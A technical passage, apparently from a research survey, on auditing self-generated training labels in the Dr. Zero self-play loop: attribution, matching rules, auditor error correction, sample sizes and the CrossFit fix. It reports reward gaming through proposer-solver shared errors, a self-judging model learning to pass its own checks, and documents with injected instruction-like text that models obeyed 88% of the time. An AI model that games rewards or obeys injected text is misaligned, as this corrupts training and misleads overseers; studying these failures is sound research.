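Chen and colleagues checked Dr. Zero's labels against the source passages for the questions. A passage can be wrong or out of date, so a label that matches it can still be false. It can also leave out the fact in question, so a label can be true even if the passage doesn't support it.

Suppose a passage reads: "Ferries to the island of Skerra leave from Port Ellis. The service from Dunmore closed in 2009." The proposer writes the question "From which port can you take a ferry to Skerra?" The right verdict depends on the label and on the facts, all of them invented here:

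| Label | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Port Ellis | Ferries still leave from Port Ellis | Supported and true |
| Port Ellis | The ferry has since moved to another port | Supported but false |
| Marrick | A summer boat also leaves from Marrick | True but unsupported |
| Dunmore | The Dunmore service never reopened | Contradicted |

An auditor with only the passage would accept "Port Ellis" whether or not the ferry had moved. It would reject "Dunmore", probably rightly, though that service might have reopened since the passage was written. The passage doesn't rule out "Marrick", so the fair verdict is "unresolved", but an auditor that assumes Port Ellis is the only answer will mark it wrong.

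### The "according to" test

Agreement with a source is usually called attribution. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement $s$, understood as of a time $t$, as attributable to a set of passages $P$ if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$".

The test needs a complete statement, so an auditor first has to combine the question with the label, as in "According to the passage, you can take a ferry to Skerra from Port Ellis." The hearer may do some reasoning. In one of their examples, a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the hearer has to do the subtraction.

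It is less clear how much reasoning to allow. In another example, the evidence lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether the evidence alone supports the claim.

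A document's date matters because some statements become false over time. "You can take a ferry from Port Ellis" may have been true when someone wrote the passage and false when the auditor read it. Auditors who record each document's date can at least distinguish labels that were never right from those that are outdated.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition and suggest measuring the quality of the source separately. By their standard, what Chen and colleagues call label truth is closer to a measure of support. Support is mostly what the Chen audit needs to measure, since a proposer that faithfully repeats a mistaken article hasn't misread it. But the solver still learns something false from the label, and the audit counts the resulting match as correct.

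*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how often this could happen. A program searched for contradictions to 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia and flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The program may have missed some contradictions, and it could not have caught an error that no other article contradicts. On the other hand, when two articles disagree, the one the proposer read may be right.

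Mistakes in Wikipedia can't explain why the auditor rejected about a quarter of Dr. Zero's third-round labels, because a label copied from a mistaken passage passes the audit. They probably don't explain the rise in false agreement either, unless later proposers used mistaken passages more often. But 3.3% is several times the first-round false agreement of 0.3% to 0.4%, so the real share of matches on a false answer may have been well above those figures from the start. The rise in false agreement is therefore better evidence than its level.

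Labels that are true but unsupported have a different cause. A language model retains facts from its original training, so it can give a correct answer that none of its evidence contains. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, measured this in agents that search a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short links such as "Port Ellis – has ferry to – Skerra". One agent answered 39.33% of test questions correctly, but the right answer appeared in its search results for only 35.70% of the questions. At least 9.2% of its correct answers therefore came from somewhere else, presumably memory.

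### Questions that need more than one document

Many of Dr. Zero's questions are meant to rest partly on facts from outside the source document. Suppose the proposer asks who designed the lighthouse at the port from which ferries leave for Skerra. The ferry passage names the port, Port Ellis, but the designer's name is on another page. An auditor with only the ferry passage can confirm the port but not the designer. It should leave the case unresolved, but it might accept the label because the port is right, or fill in the designer from memory.

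Rashkin and colleagues allow $P$ to contain several passages, so an audit can use more than one. The practical remedy is to save every document the proposer consulted, since Tan and colleagues check labels against those documents. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes a different check, in which the solver must answer the question using all of the proposer's search results but without its search tool. Without a check of this kind, the proposer could beat the solver by writing incorrect questions that nobody can solve. In both systems, though, the checker is the same model as the proposer or an earlier copy of it, so the two may misread the evidence in the same way.

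Tan and colleagues found that a proposer may stay so close to the starting document that this document alone contains the answer, even when the proposer is told to write multi-step questions. The low share of unresolved cases in the Dr. Zero audit is therefore weak evidence that the auditor could follow multi-step questions, since many of the questions may have had only one step.

### Several right answers and several wordings

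If boats to Skerra leave from both Port Ellis and Marrick, a solver that answers "Marrick" to a question labelled "Port Ellis" is right but gets no reward. *A²Search* (2025) argues that standard question-answering benchmarks produce inappropriate training signals in the same way, because they assume one correct answer. Its method has a model attempt each question several times, checks the different answers against evidence, and keeps every answer that the evidence supports. The reward then allows for more than one correct answer. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, using a score that also allows for several answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4%, compared with 46.2% for a 32-billion-parameter competitor.

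When a question has more than one correct answer, an auditor that uses a single reference answer can make two mistakes. If the reference is "Port Ellis" and only the solver answers "Marrick", the auditor marks a correct answer wrong. If the label and the solver's answer are both "Marrick", it records false agreement, although both are right. The second mistake would inflate the central figure in the Dr. Zero audit, and could produce an apparent rise over the rounds if later questions were vaguer.

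Given the published third-round figures, there can be almost no pairs in which the label and the solver's answer differ but both count as right. Perhaps few questions had two right answers, or perhaps the auditor accepted only one answer to each.

Answers can also differ only in their wording, and simple matching rules handle this badly. Exact match requires the answer and the reference to be the same. Containment requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer. Chen and colleagues use containment for their benchmark scores, after removing differences of case, punctuation, spacing and words such as "the". A third rule counts shared words. If $P$ is now the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, the score is

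$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each rule fails on some ordinary cases:

| Reference | Answer | Right? | Exact match | Containment | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey University | Massey University, New Zealand | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 |
| Massey University | Massey | Yes | No | No | 0.67 |
| York | New York | No | No | Yes | 0.67 |
| 1891 | 1887 or 1891 | No | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Opened in 1891 | Opened in 1887 | No | No | No | 0.67 |

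Exact match rejects both right answers. Containment rejects one of them and accepts two wrong answers, including one that just lists both possible dates. The word count gives the same score to two right answers and two wrong ones, so no threshold could separate them.

A language model that judges answers by meaning should avoid most of these errors, but its judgments may differ from the matches that the training loop rewarded. An auditor needs to record both, because when the loop rejects a correct answer for its wording, the rejection is a fault in the matching rule and isn't evidence about the label.

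### The original document or a fresh search

An auditor can search for evidence again instead of opening the saved document. A newer page might show that the Skerra ferry has moved, and a second description of a bridge's opening might expose a mistake in the first. New evidence is also less likely to contain the confusing sentence that misled the proposer.

When a label is checked against search results, a failed search looks just like a wrong label. In *S³-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) check against both source documents and search results when they build training questions for a search agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers each question twice, once from its source documents and once from 40 documents returned by a keyword search. They keep the question only if the two answers share enough words. They don't require an exact match because that would discard too many questions.

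A question can fail the test because the keyword search missed the page that contains the answer. Discarding the question is sensible for training, since the agent will have to use the same search method. In an audit, discarding it would be a mistake, because the label may be correct.

Searches miss many necessary documents. In tests by Goel and colleagues, an ordinary search followed by an answer found 72.5% of the necessary documents on one set of multi-step questions and only 43.5% on another. Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right and a fresh search finds the necessary evidence for 70% of questions, whether or not the label is right. An auditor that treats missing evidence as a sign of error would confirm only 56 labels and report the other 44 as wrong, although only 20 are.

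The choice of evidence can change the verdict even when the search works. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* also examines FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. It reports that the verdict on 7.3% of the claims marked as supported depends on which article one consults.

The original document is better evidence than a fresh search of whether the proposer misread what it was given, but a fresh search is better for checking whether the label is true now. An audit could use both, and the labels on which they disagree would most need a person's attention.

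### When reading the document does not help

All of this assumes that a model with the document in front of it answers better than one without. Fan and colleagues tested the assumption in DARC, where a copy of the model that can see the document produces labels by majority vote, and a copy that sees only the question learns from them. They looked at the questions on which answers given with and without the document differed, and counted how often the version with the document did better:

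| Model | Short documents | Medium | Long (over 5,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.9% | 54.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.5% | 60.0% | 48.7% |

Short documents helped the 4-billion-parameter model only slightly, and long ones clearly hurt it. Fan and colleagues suggest that long documents contain too much irrelevant text. The larger model, which had also been trained to follow instructions, did better at every length but still gained nothing from long documents.

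These percentages cover only disputed questions, so they don't show how accurate either version was overall. How much a document helps also depends on the kind of question. Half of the documents used to train DARC's proposer came from a mathematics collection, and a model can often solve a mathematics problem without seeing the document it came from. It is much less likely to guess when a particular bridge opened. In the full system, labels made with the document still led to slightly better results than ordinary majority votes, averaging 66.7 instead of 65.0 on mathematics benchmarks and 34.1 instead of 33.6 on general ones.

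A much stronger auditor should cope better with long documents, but it reads the same text as the proposer and can make the same mistake. If both take 1887, the year work on the railway bridge began, as its opening date, the audit records the label as correct, and a solver that repeats the error seems right. Chen and colleagues warn that a stable majority doesn't imply correctness when the models producing the labels share evidence and parameters. Their auditor was a different model from the one that wrote the labels, but this removes only part of the problem.

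Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Study Reconsidered* that some passages mislead many models. They inserted text that resembled instructions into documents and had six models from three families answer questions about them. The models often followed the inserted text instead of doing the requested task, and larger models were not reliably safer. Filtering out such passages beforehand cut the average rate at which this happened from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the ordinary text. The 88% rate applies only to documents that contain such a passage, which should be rare in an encyclopedia but less so in pages collected from the open web. An auditor from another company might still be misled by the same passage as the proposer.

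Alimaskina and colleagues also studied which parts of a document a model asks about. From each of three collections of documents, they generated thousands of questions and other requests, and traced every one to the text that supported its answer. The questions covered about 75% to 94% of the text, depending on the collection and the model. Nearly all of this coverage came early, and later questions mostly returned to the same places. Different prompts often led to the same places too. When the researchers added a line above a paragraph calling it the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

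Uneven coverage limits what an audit can show about how well a proposer reads. If 20 questions come from one sentence, a single reading of that sentence can make all 20 labels right or wrong, and the audit would count one success or failure many times. Repeated questions also give a solver more chances to encounter an error it has already learned, as in Chen and colleagues' account of co-cheating. Their proposer, unlike the one in this experiment, changed during training, so it may have spread its questions differently.

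Some questions had no basis in the document. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, 13.3% of the items from one collection lacked reliable support in the text, compared with 0.6% from another. An auditor would probably leave many of these unsupported items unresolved, and dropping them from the audit would hide a fault in the proposer.

### Checks that don't depend on reading

In some fields an auditor can replace reading with a mechanical test. To check an answer about what a program prints, the auditor can run the program. To check how many zeros 100! ends with, the auditor can have a computer calculate the number and count the zeros, of which there are 24. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

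These methods give the same result every time, and popular misconceptions don't affect them. They can also show that a question has no answer, as with the impossible rectangle, where an auditor that relied on the solver's working might have accepted $5+\sqrt{5}$.

Someone has to translate the question into a form that a computer can use, and the translation can be wrong. If the question is how many zeros 100! ends with, a program that counted every zero in the number would run without errors but return the wrong answer. A valid formal proof may likewise prove a slightly different statement from the intended one.

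Sun and colleagues attach a formal query to each question they generate and keep the question only if running the query on a knowledge graph returns the intended answer. This check doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a sentence, but it confirms only that the answer agrees with the graph, which they acknowledge may be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

Most of Dr. Zero's questions concern people, places and events, so their answers can't be checked by computation. Anyone who doubts the date in the article about the railway bridge has to find another text, such as a newspaper from the week of the opening. That text could also be wrong, but two writers working independently are less likely to make the same mistake.

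## How far to trust the auditor and its numbers

An auditor accepts some wrong labels and rejects some right ones. If these mistakes become more or less common over the rounds, the audit can show drift that didn't happen or miss drift that did. Chance can cause the same errors when the auditor checks only a small sample.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Suppose a share $p$ of the labels is correct. The auditor accepts a share $t$ of the correct labels (its true acceptance rate) and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). The share it accepts overall is

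$$a = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

Take an invented loop whose labels get worse while its wrong labels become harder to spot:

| Measure | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Correct labels the auditor accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong labels the auditor accepts | 20% | 35% |
| All labels the auditor accepts | 76% | 71% |

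Of 100 labels from the late round, the auditor accepts 57 of the 60 correct ones and 14 of the 40 wrong ones, or 71 in total. Label accuracy fell by 15 points, but the auditor's acceptance rate fell by only about 5. The formula recovers the true accuracy in both rounds if it uses each round's own error rates. If it uses only the early round's error rates, it gives (71 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 68%, for the late round, which still misses more than half of the fall.

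An auditor whose error rates stay constant can't create false drift, but it makes real drift look smaller. With the early rates in the table, the accepted share changes by only three quarters as much as accuracy does. An auditor can create false drift if it starts to reject more correct labels. Suppose accuracy stays at 75%, but the documents get longer and the true acceptance rate drops from 95% to 85%. The accepted share then falls from 76% to 69%.

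### When wrong answers become more convincing

False acceptance can rise steeply during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured by a hidden comparison with the true answers, stayed near 20%.

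Other models also judged the answers from before and after this training, though they had no part in it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

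After training, Qwen3-4B accepted right answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The correction formula still holds, but it is nearly useless because a one-point error in the accepted share would move the corrected figure by 17 points.

Requiring three judges to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their mistakes had been independent.

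Conditions were unusually bad in this experiment. The training rewarded answers that a judge accepted, which Dr. Zero's training doesn't do, and the model answered without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. When it did reason at length and got most problems right, the gap between the accepted share and true accuracy after training was about 9 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, the accepted share rose in only three of five runs. The table still shows that a judge's false acceptance rate depends on the answers it is given, so an auditor that did well on first-round labels needs to be tested again on labels from later rounds.

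Zhou also found that making Qwen3-4B write down its own answer before comparing was an effective protection. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to work out the answer itself before judging. Both figures come from an audit set of only 128 questions, but the difference is very large.

If a judge answers each question independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. So its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which makes its limit 7%. The method needs a capable judge. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to a solution before judging made its verdicts slightly worse.

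GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer before judging Dr. Zero's labels, so its audit probably resembles the safer procedure. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the model could see the labels while working out its answer. Seeing them may matter little if the model had to write its answer down before judging, but just telling it to work one out would be a much weaker safeguard.

### How many labels to check

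Even a perfect auditor can be misled by a small sample. If it checks $n$ labels drawn at random, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 labels and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is 6 points either way. For the difference between two rounds of 200 labels each, it is about 8.5 points. Li and colleagues, using samples of 200, found a 37-point fall in the share of valid questions in R-Zero, which is far larger than that margin.

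Someone planning an audit can work backwards from the smallest change worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each round needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

labels, where $p$ is the average accuracy of the two rounds. For accuracies near 75%, this gives:

| Change to detect | Labels needed in each round |
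|---|---|
| 15 points | 130 |
| 10 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 1,180 |
| 3 points | 3,270 |

The auditor's mistakes increase the number of labels needed to detect a change. A perfect auditor could detect the invented fall from 75% to 60% with about 150 labels a round. The auditor in that example would measure a fall of only about 5 points, so it would need about 1,100 labels a round.

With 200 labels a round, an audit would detect a real fall of 3 points only about one time in ten. When it did, the published change would be at least 8.5 points, nearly three times the real one. Audits can also produce false alarms. If accuracy is the same in five rounds and someone tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is nearly 30%.

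Rare errors need to be collected separately, because a random sample may contain too few to study. If false agreement is 0.4%, a sample of 200 pairs will contain less than one case on average, and finding none is still compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *RealCompanion*, when they studied conversations between ten people and an AI companion. Only 40 of the 1,169 messages in their random sample depended on something said much earlier. They used the random sample to measure how common such messages are, and collected more of them separately to study how AI systems respond. An audit can do the same with shared errors, as long as the extra cases are left out of the overall percentage.

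### Answers that are not independent

These formulas assume that each observation is independent, which isn't true of five answers to one question. All five share one label, so for label truth they count as a single observation. The solver's answers also tend to be right or wrong together. If each question has $m$ answers and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the effective number of observations is the total divided by

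$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If 200 questions have five answers each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is the 1,000 answers divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, or about 333. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is then about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 if all 1,000 answers were independent.

Labels from the same document tend to be right or wrong together, because one misreading can affect several of them. One way to account for this is to repeatedly draw whole documents at random, with replacement, recalculate the result each time, and see how much it varies.

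A paired comparison, in which an early solver and a late one label the same questions, can be more precise because easy and hard questions affect both solvers in the same way, so much of the noise cancels. Using a fixed set of questions also holds difficulty constant, as in Fan and colleagues' comparison of R-Zero's solvers.

### Unresolved cases

Suppose an auditor accepts 600 of 1,000 labels, rejects 200 and leaves 200 unresolved. People usually report that 75% of the resolved labels are correct. But the share of all 1,000 labels that are correct could be anywhere from 60%, if every unresolved label is wrong, to 80%, if every one is right. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from missing verdicts rather than chance.

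The 75% figure applies to all the labels only if the unresolved ones are as accurate as the rest. They may well be less accurate, since a proposer that guesses an answer will often have no evidence for it. If the unresolved share changes over time, accuracy among resolved labels can rise simply because the auditor stops resolving difficult cases.

### Testing the auditor

One way to test an auditor is to give it questions with known answers. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes easier problems to help it learn from hard ones, and keeps those it answers consistently. Claude Opus 5 audited 27,563 of these self-written problems. To test the auditor, they also had it attempt 5,757 of the harder originals with known numerical answers, and it got 93.5% right.

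That is good evidence that it could solve the easier problems, but solving and judging are different tasks. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of its problems and still accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. Claude Opus 5 is much more capable and was told to solve each problem before judging. Still, the 93.5% is neither its true acceptance rate nor its false acceptance rate. Measuring those would require testing it on labels already known to be right or wrong, presented exactly as in the audit. Some of the problems would have to be ill-posed, because the auditor found that only 36.6% of the discarded self-written problems were well-posed, whereas the check used ordinary problems with answers.

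The audit results limit how high the auditor's false acceptance rate could be. Claude Opus 5 judged 78.3% of the kept problems and 26.6% of the discarded ones to be sound, meaning well-posed and correctly answered. If an auditor accepts sound problems more often than unsound ones, the share it accepts can't be lower than its false acceptance rate. That rate was therefore at most 26.6%, assuming it was the same for both groups. If the auditor also accepted 95% of sound problems, between 76% and 82% of the kept problems were actually sound. Chen, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that no person verified the auditor's verdicts.

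*Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a human check of a model that draws charts and then reads them to find its own mistakes. On clean charts drawn by a program, the model's reading accuracy rose from 87.1% to 99.1% over three rounds of training. People also checked 392 questions about charts the model had drawn, without knowing which version drew each chart or how the model had read it. On these charts, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 82.4%. The model wrongly accepted 34.1% of the missing requirements both before and after training, while its false rejections fell from 10.6% to 3.8%.

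The clean charts had made the reader seem much better at its real task than it was. These error rates also show how changing the auditor can raise scores when the charts haven't improved. People found that 213 of the 392 requirements (54%) had been met. The published rates imply that, on the same charts, the untrained reader would accept about 64% of the requirements and the trained one about 68%. Wang, Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by scoring every round with the untrained reader. They also used a judge from outside the project. Both scorers found that the charts had improved, but on one test set they put the gain at 14.5 and 20.5 points, so the direction of a change may be more reliable than its size.

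The human sample was too small for fine distinctions. The 3.9-point rise in accuracy has a 95% interval from 0.0 to 7.9, calculated by resampling whole images because each one supplied two questions. The false acceptance rate is based on 179 missing requirements and has a margin of about 7 points, which is large enough to matter in the correction formula. In the late round of the invented loop, raising the false acceptance rate from 28% to 42% would lower the corrected accuracy from 64% to 55%.

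A human check can be even more useful before the main study. In a 210-question trial, the reader agreed with people on only 47% of the questions about text in the charts, so Wang, Shi and colleagues added a separate text-recognition program to their measurements before the first round.

People who check an auditor's work should also read some of the labels it accepted. Rechecking only the rejected labels can reveal correct ones that the auditor turned down, but not wrong ones that it accepted. Behnam and colleagues partly addressed this by having a model verify the links between each message and earlier parts of the conversation. The model could remove a link but not add one, so its mistakes could only lower the measured need for earlier messages. The researchers also released the claims that later failed the audit, so others can check those decisions.

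### A baseline with no training

Even with a reliable auditor, a model can appear to change when it hasn't been trained. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem and having the model always choose its most probable words. The model seemed to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained it for six. Most of these changes came from the way the server processes requests together. Running the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When 128 answers per problem were averaged instead, the unchanged model showed one loss and no gains.

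They found a subtler error in a common measure of new ability, which counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. The measure counted 7 of 25 competition problems as newly solved even when the model had not been trained. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but that single comparison was misleading. Over 110 comparisons between runs of the untrained model, the stricter rule still produced an average false rate of 5.8%.

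For a label audit, the equivalent is to run the whole loop with model updates switched off and audit it in the same way. Any rise in false agreement in that run would be an artefact. A test that needs less compute is to have the auditor judge the same saved records twice. This shows how much its verdicts vary but can't reveal mistakes it makes both times.

### Combining human and machine verdicts

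Human labels are expensive, and machine verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few of the first with many of the second. The machine judges a large set of $N$ labels, and people and the machine both judge a smaller random set of $n$. The average difference on the smaller set then corrects the machine's result on the larger one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j - v_j\right)$$

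Here $v$ is 1 if the machine accepts a label and 0 if it doesn't, and $h$ is the human verdict on the same scale.

Take the late round of the invented loop, in which 60% of labels are correct. The auditor judges 1,600 labels and accepts 71% of them. People and the auditor also judge another 200, with these results:

| Human verdict | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 114 | 6 |
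| Wrong | 28 | 52 |

The auditor accepted 28 labels that people judged wrong and rejected 6 that they judged correct. The correction is (6 − 28) / 200, or −11 points, which lowers 71% to 60%. Unlike the earlier formula, this method doesn't depend on error rates measured on another set of labels.

The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(v)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(h-v)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 5.9 points, compared with 6.8 from the 200 human labels alone. The gain is small because this auditor is poor. If it accepted 97% of correct labels and only 5% of wrong ones, the margin would be about 3.6 points. To match that by human labelling alone, people would have to check about 700 labels.

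With 1,600 machine verdicts in each round and no human labels, the audit would show a fall of about 5 points, with a margin of 3, when the true fall is 15. Adding 200 human labels in each round would centre the estimate on 15 points but widen the margin to about 7.5.

The human sample must be random, and it must come from the round in question because the auditor's error rates can change between rounds. People also make mistakes, but the method treats their verdicts as correct. If they all misread an article the same way the auditor does, the correction will miss the error.

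### Applying the tests to the Dr. Zero audit

Without the auditor's error rates, the published percentages are only rough estimates of how accurate Dr. Zero's labels are. Chen and colleagues report that 74.7% of labels were correct in the third round for the smaller model. Assuming the auditor accepted 95% of correct labels, the true figure would be 77% if it also accepted 5% of incorrect ones, and 66% if it accepted 35% of them.

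The rise in false agreement is better supported. A match counts as false agreement whenever the auditor rejects it, so the total includes any correct matches the auditor wrongly rejected. In the first round the total was under 0.5% of pairs with either model, so the auditor made very few of these mistakes then. For such mistakes to explain the whole rise, the auditor would need to have wrongly rejected about 8% of all matches with the smaller model and 11% with the larger one by the third round. Vaguer questions in later rounds could have this effect, but the change would have to be large.

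Sampling error can't explain the rise either. In the third round, the margin of error is about 1.3 points on the smaller model's 6.1% and 1.5 points on the larger model's 8.8%. These margins are based on only the 1,600 questions that the solver trains on in a round, with the unresolved share left out and the five answers to each question treated as one observation. The 2.7-point difference between the models is less certain. Its margin is about 2 points, and would grow to 2.8 if questions from the same document were similar enough to halve the effective sample. None of these margins covers variation between training runs.

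The sample size also limits the claim that the share of true labels stagnated or declined. With about 1,370 resolved labels a round, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

Because 14% of third-round cases have no verdict, label truth for the smaller model could be anywhere from 64% to 78%, and false agreement from 5% to 19%. If a similar share was unresolved in the first round, the ranges for false agreement in the two rounds overlap, so the ranges alone don't prove a rise. But the rise would disappear only if false agreement among unresolved pairs had been about 35 percentage points higher in the first round than in the third for the smaller model, and about 52 points higher for the larger one. That is hard to believe, because false agreement was so rare among resolved first-round pairs.

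Chen and colleagues do not report auditing a loop with training switched off. The first round is a partial substitute because it starts from the untrained model, but it can't show how much the figures would vary without training.

A modest human check would remove much of the remaining doubt, and it should focus on matches that the auditor accepted. With the smaller model, these make up about 65% of third-round pairs, so if 2% of them were wrong, the actual false agreement rate would be 1.3 points higher than reported. If 10% of the rejected matches were correct, the rate would be 0.6 points lower. At error rates like these, reading 400 accepted matches and 100 rejected ones, each from a different question, would show how much the auditor's errors change the false agreement rate, to within about one point.

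## What to change when an audit finds drift

An audit can find that labels are getting worse, or that the solver repeats more of the wrong ones, without showing what to fix. Researchers disagree about whether to correct the labels, change which model's answers determine the proposer's reward, or bring in correct answers from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues tried the first two on Dr. Zero, rerunning all three rounds with each change. Changing which model's answers determined the reward worked much better than correcting the labels.

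### Checking each label before training

Their first repair, multi-sample verification, tests every question before the solver trains on it:

1. The model answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it. It never sees the proposer's label.
2. In each set of three, the program looks for an answer that appears at least twice.
3. If both sets have one and the two match, the question enters training with that answer as its label, replacing the proposer's.
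4. Otherwise, the program discards the question.

In the railway bridge example, the proposer's label of 1887 is wrong. If the model answers 1891, 1891 and 1887 with the article, and 1891, 1889 and 1891 without it, both majorities are 1891, so the question enters training with the right label. If two of the three answers with the article were 1887, the majorities would differ and the program would drop the question. But if both majorities were 1887, the question would enter training with the wrong label.

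That can easily happen because all six answers come from the same model. Chen and colleagues describe this model only as the one used in self-evolution, which could mean the untrained model or the latest solver. The latest solver would be the worse choice because it may already have learned "1887" from an earlier question about the article.

The improvement was small. By the third round, false agreement was 5.7% with the smaller model and 7.2% with the larger one, compared with 6.1% and 8.8% in the unmodified loop. The share of correct labels rose from 73.7% to 77.0% with the larger model but stayed at 74.7% with the smaller one. These labels had passed the test, but the auditor still found about a quarter of them wrong.

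The solver's answers did become about 4 points more accurate at both sizes, perhaps because the test kept easier questions. A question passes only if the model consistently reaches the same answer without the source document, so the test tends to discard the questions that depend most on the document. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting difficult tasks can lower false agreement without improving what the solver learns.

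### Changing which solver gives the feedback

Their second repair, CrossFit, doesn't check labels at all. It changes which solver's answers set the proposer's reward:

1. The program puts each source document permanently in group A or group B. Every question written from a document belongs to that document's group.
2. Two auxiliary solvers train alongside the main one, one only on questions from group A and the other only on questions from group B.
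3. From the second round on, the solver trained on B answers new questions from A, and the solver trained on A answers new questions from B. The program counts how many of the five answers match the label and calculates the proposer's reward with Dr. Zero's original formula.
4. The main solver still trains on all the questions, but its answers no longer affect the proposer's reward.

Suppose the bridge article is in group A and the main solver has learned that the bridge opened in 1887. The proposer later generates a question about how many years before 1900 the bridge opened, with the label "13". In the unmodified loop, the main solver may well answer 13 in some of its attempts and earn the proposer a reward. Under CrossFit, the solver trained on B has not been trained on any label from this article. If it searches and answers 9 every time, the proposer gets no reward for matching answers.

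The name comes from cross-fitting, a statistical technique that applies a fitted model only to data not used to fit it. Chen and colleagues use the idea without its mathematical guarantees, which don't hold for a loop whose questions keep changing.

The table gives third-round results for the smaller and the larger model, in that order:

| Measure | Unmodified loop | Verification | CrossFit | Both |
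|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 6.1%, 8.8% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 3.0%, 3.7% | 2.0%, 1.7% |
| Lost credit | 2.0%, 2.5% | 2.0%, 1.1% | 3.8%, 4.1% | 3.8%, 3.9% |
| Label truth | 74.7%, 73.7% | 74.7%, 77.0% | 81.9%, 85.1% | 84.3%, 87.8% |
| Average benchmark score | 0.400, 0.428 | 0.407, 0.436 | 0.488, 0.512 | 0.491, 0.515 |
| Reserved processor-hours | 379, 476 | 719, 903 | 650, 854 | 990, 1,281 |

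CrossFit raised label accuracy by 7 points with the smaller model and 11 with the larger one, without inspecting any labels. The proposer must have learned to write more questions that it could label correctly, as one would expect if the old reward had been encouraging shared errors.

The fall in false agreement is harder to interpret because the audit covers the answers that determine the proposer's reward, and under CrossFit those come from the auxiliary solvers. The main solver still trains on every wrong label and may repeat more of them than these figures show. Lost credit also rose, because a solver that hasn't learned a wrong label is more likely to give the right answer and lose credit for it. The share of wrong rewards, counting both kinds of error, fell from 8.1% to 6.8% with the smaller model and from 11.3% to 7.8% with the larger one.

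The benchmark scores avoid the first problem because they test the main solver. CrossFit's solver correctly answered 117 more of the 1,325 test questions than the unmodified loop's solver at the smaller size, and 110 more at the larger. It also did better than Search-R1, an agent trained on questions with externally supplied answers, which scored 0.401 and 0.434 at the two sizes. The two loops have the same first round because no auxiliary solvers exist yet. CrossFit was about 4 points ahead after the second round and more than 8 after the third.

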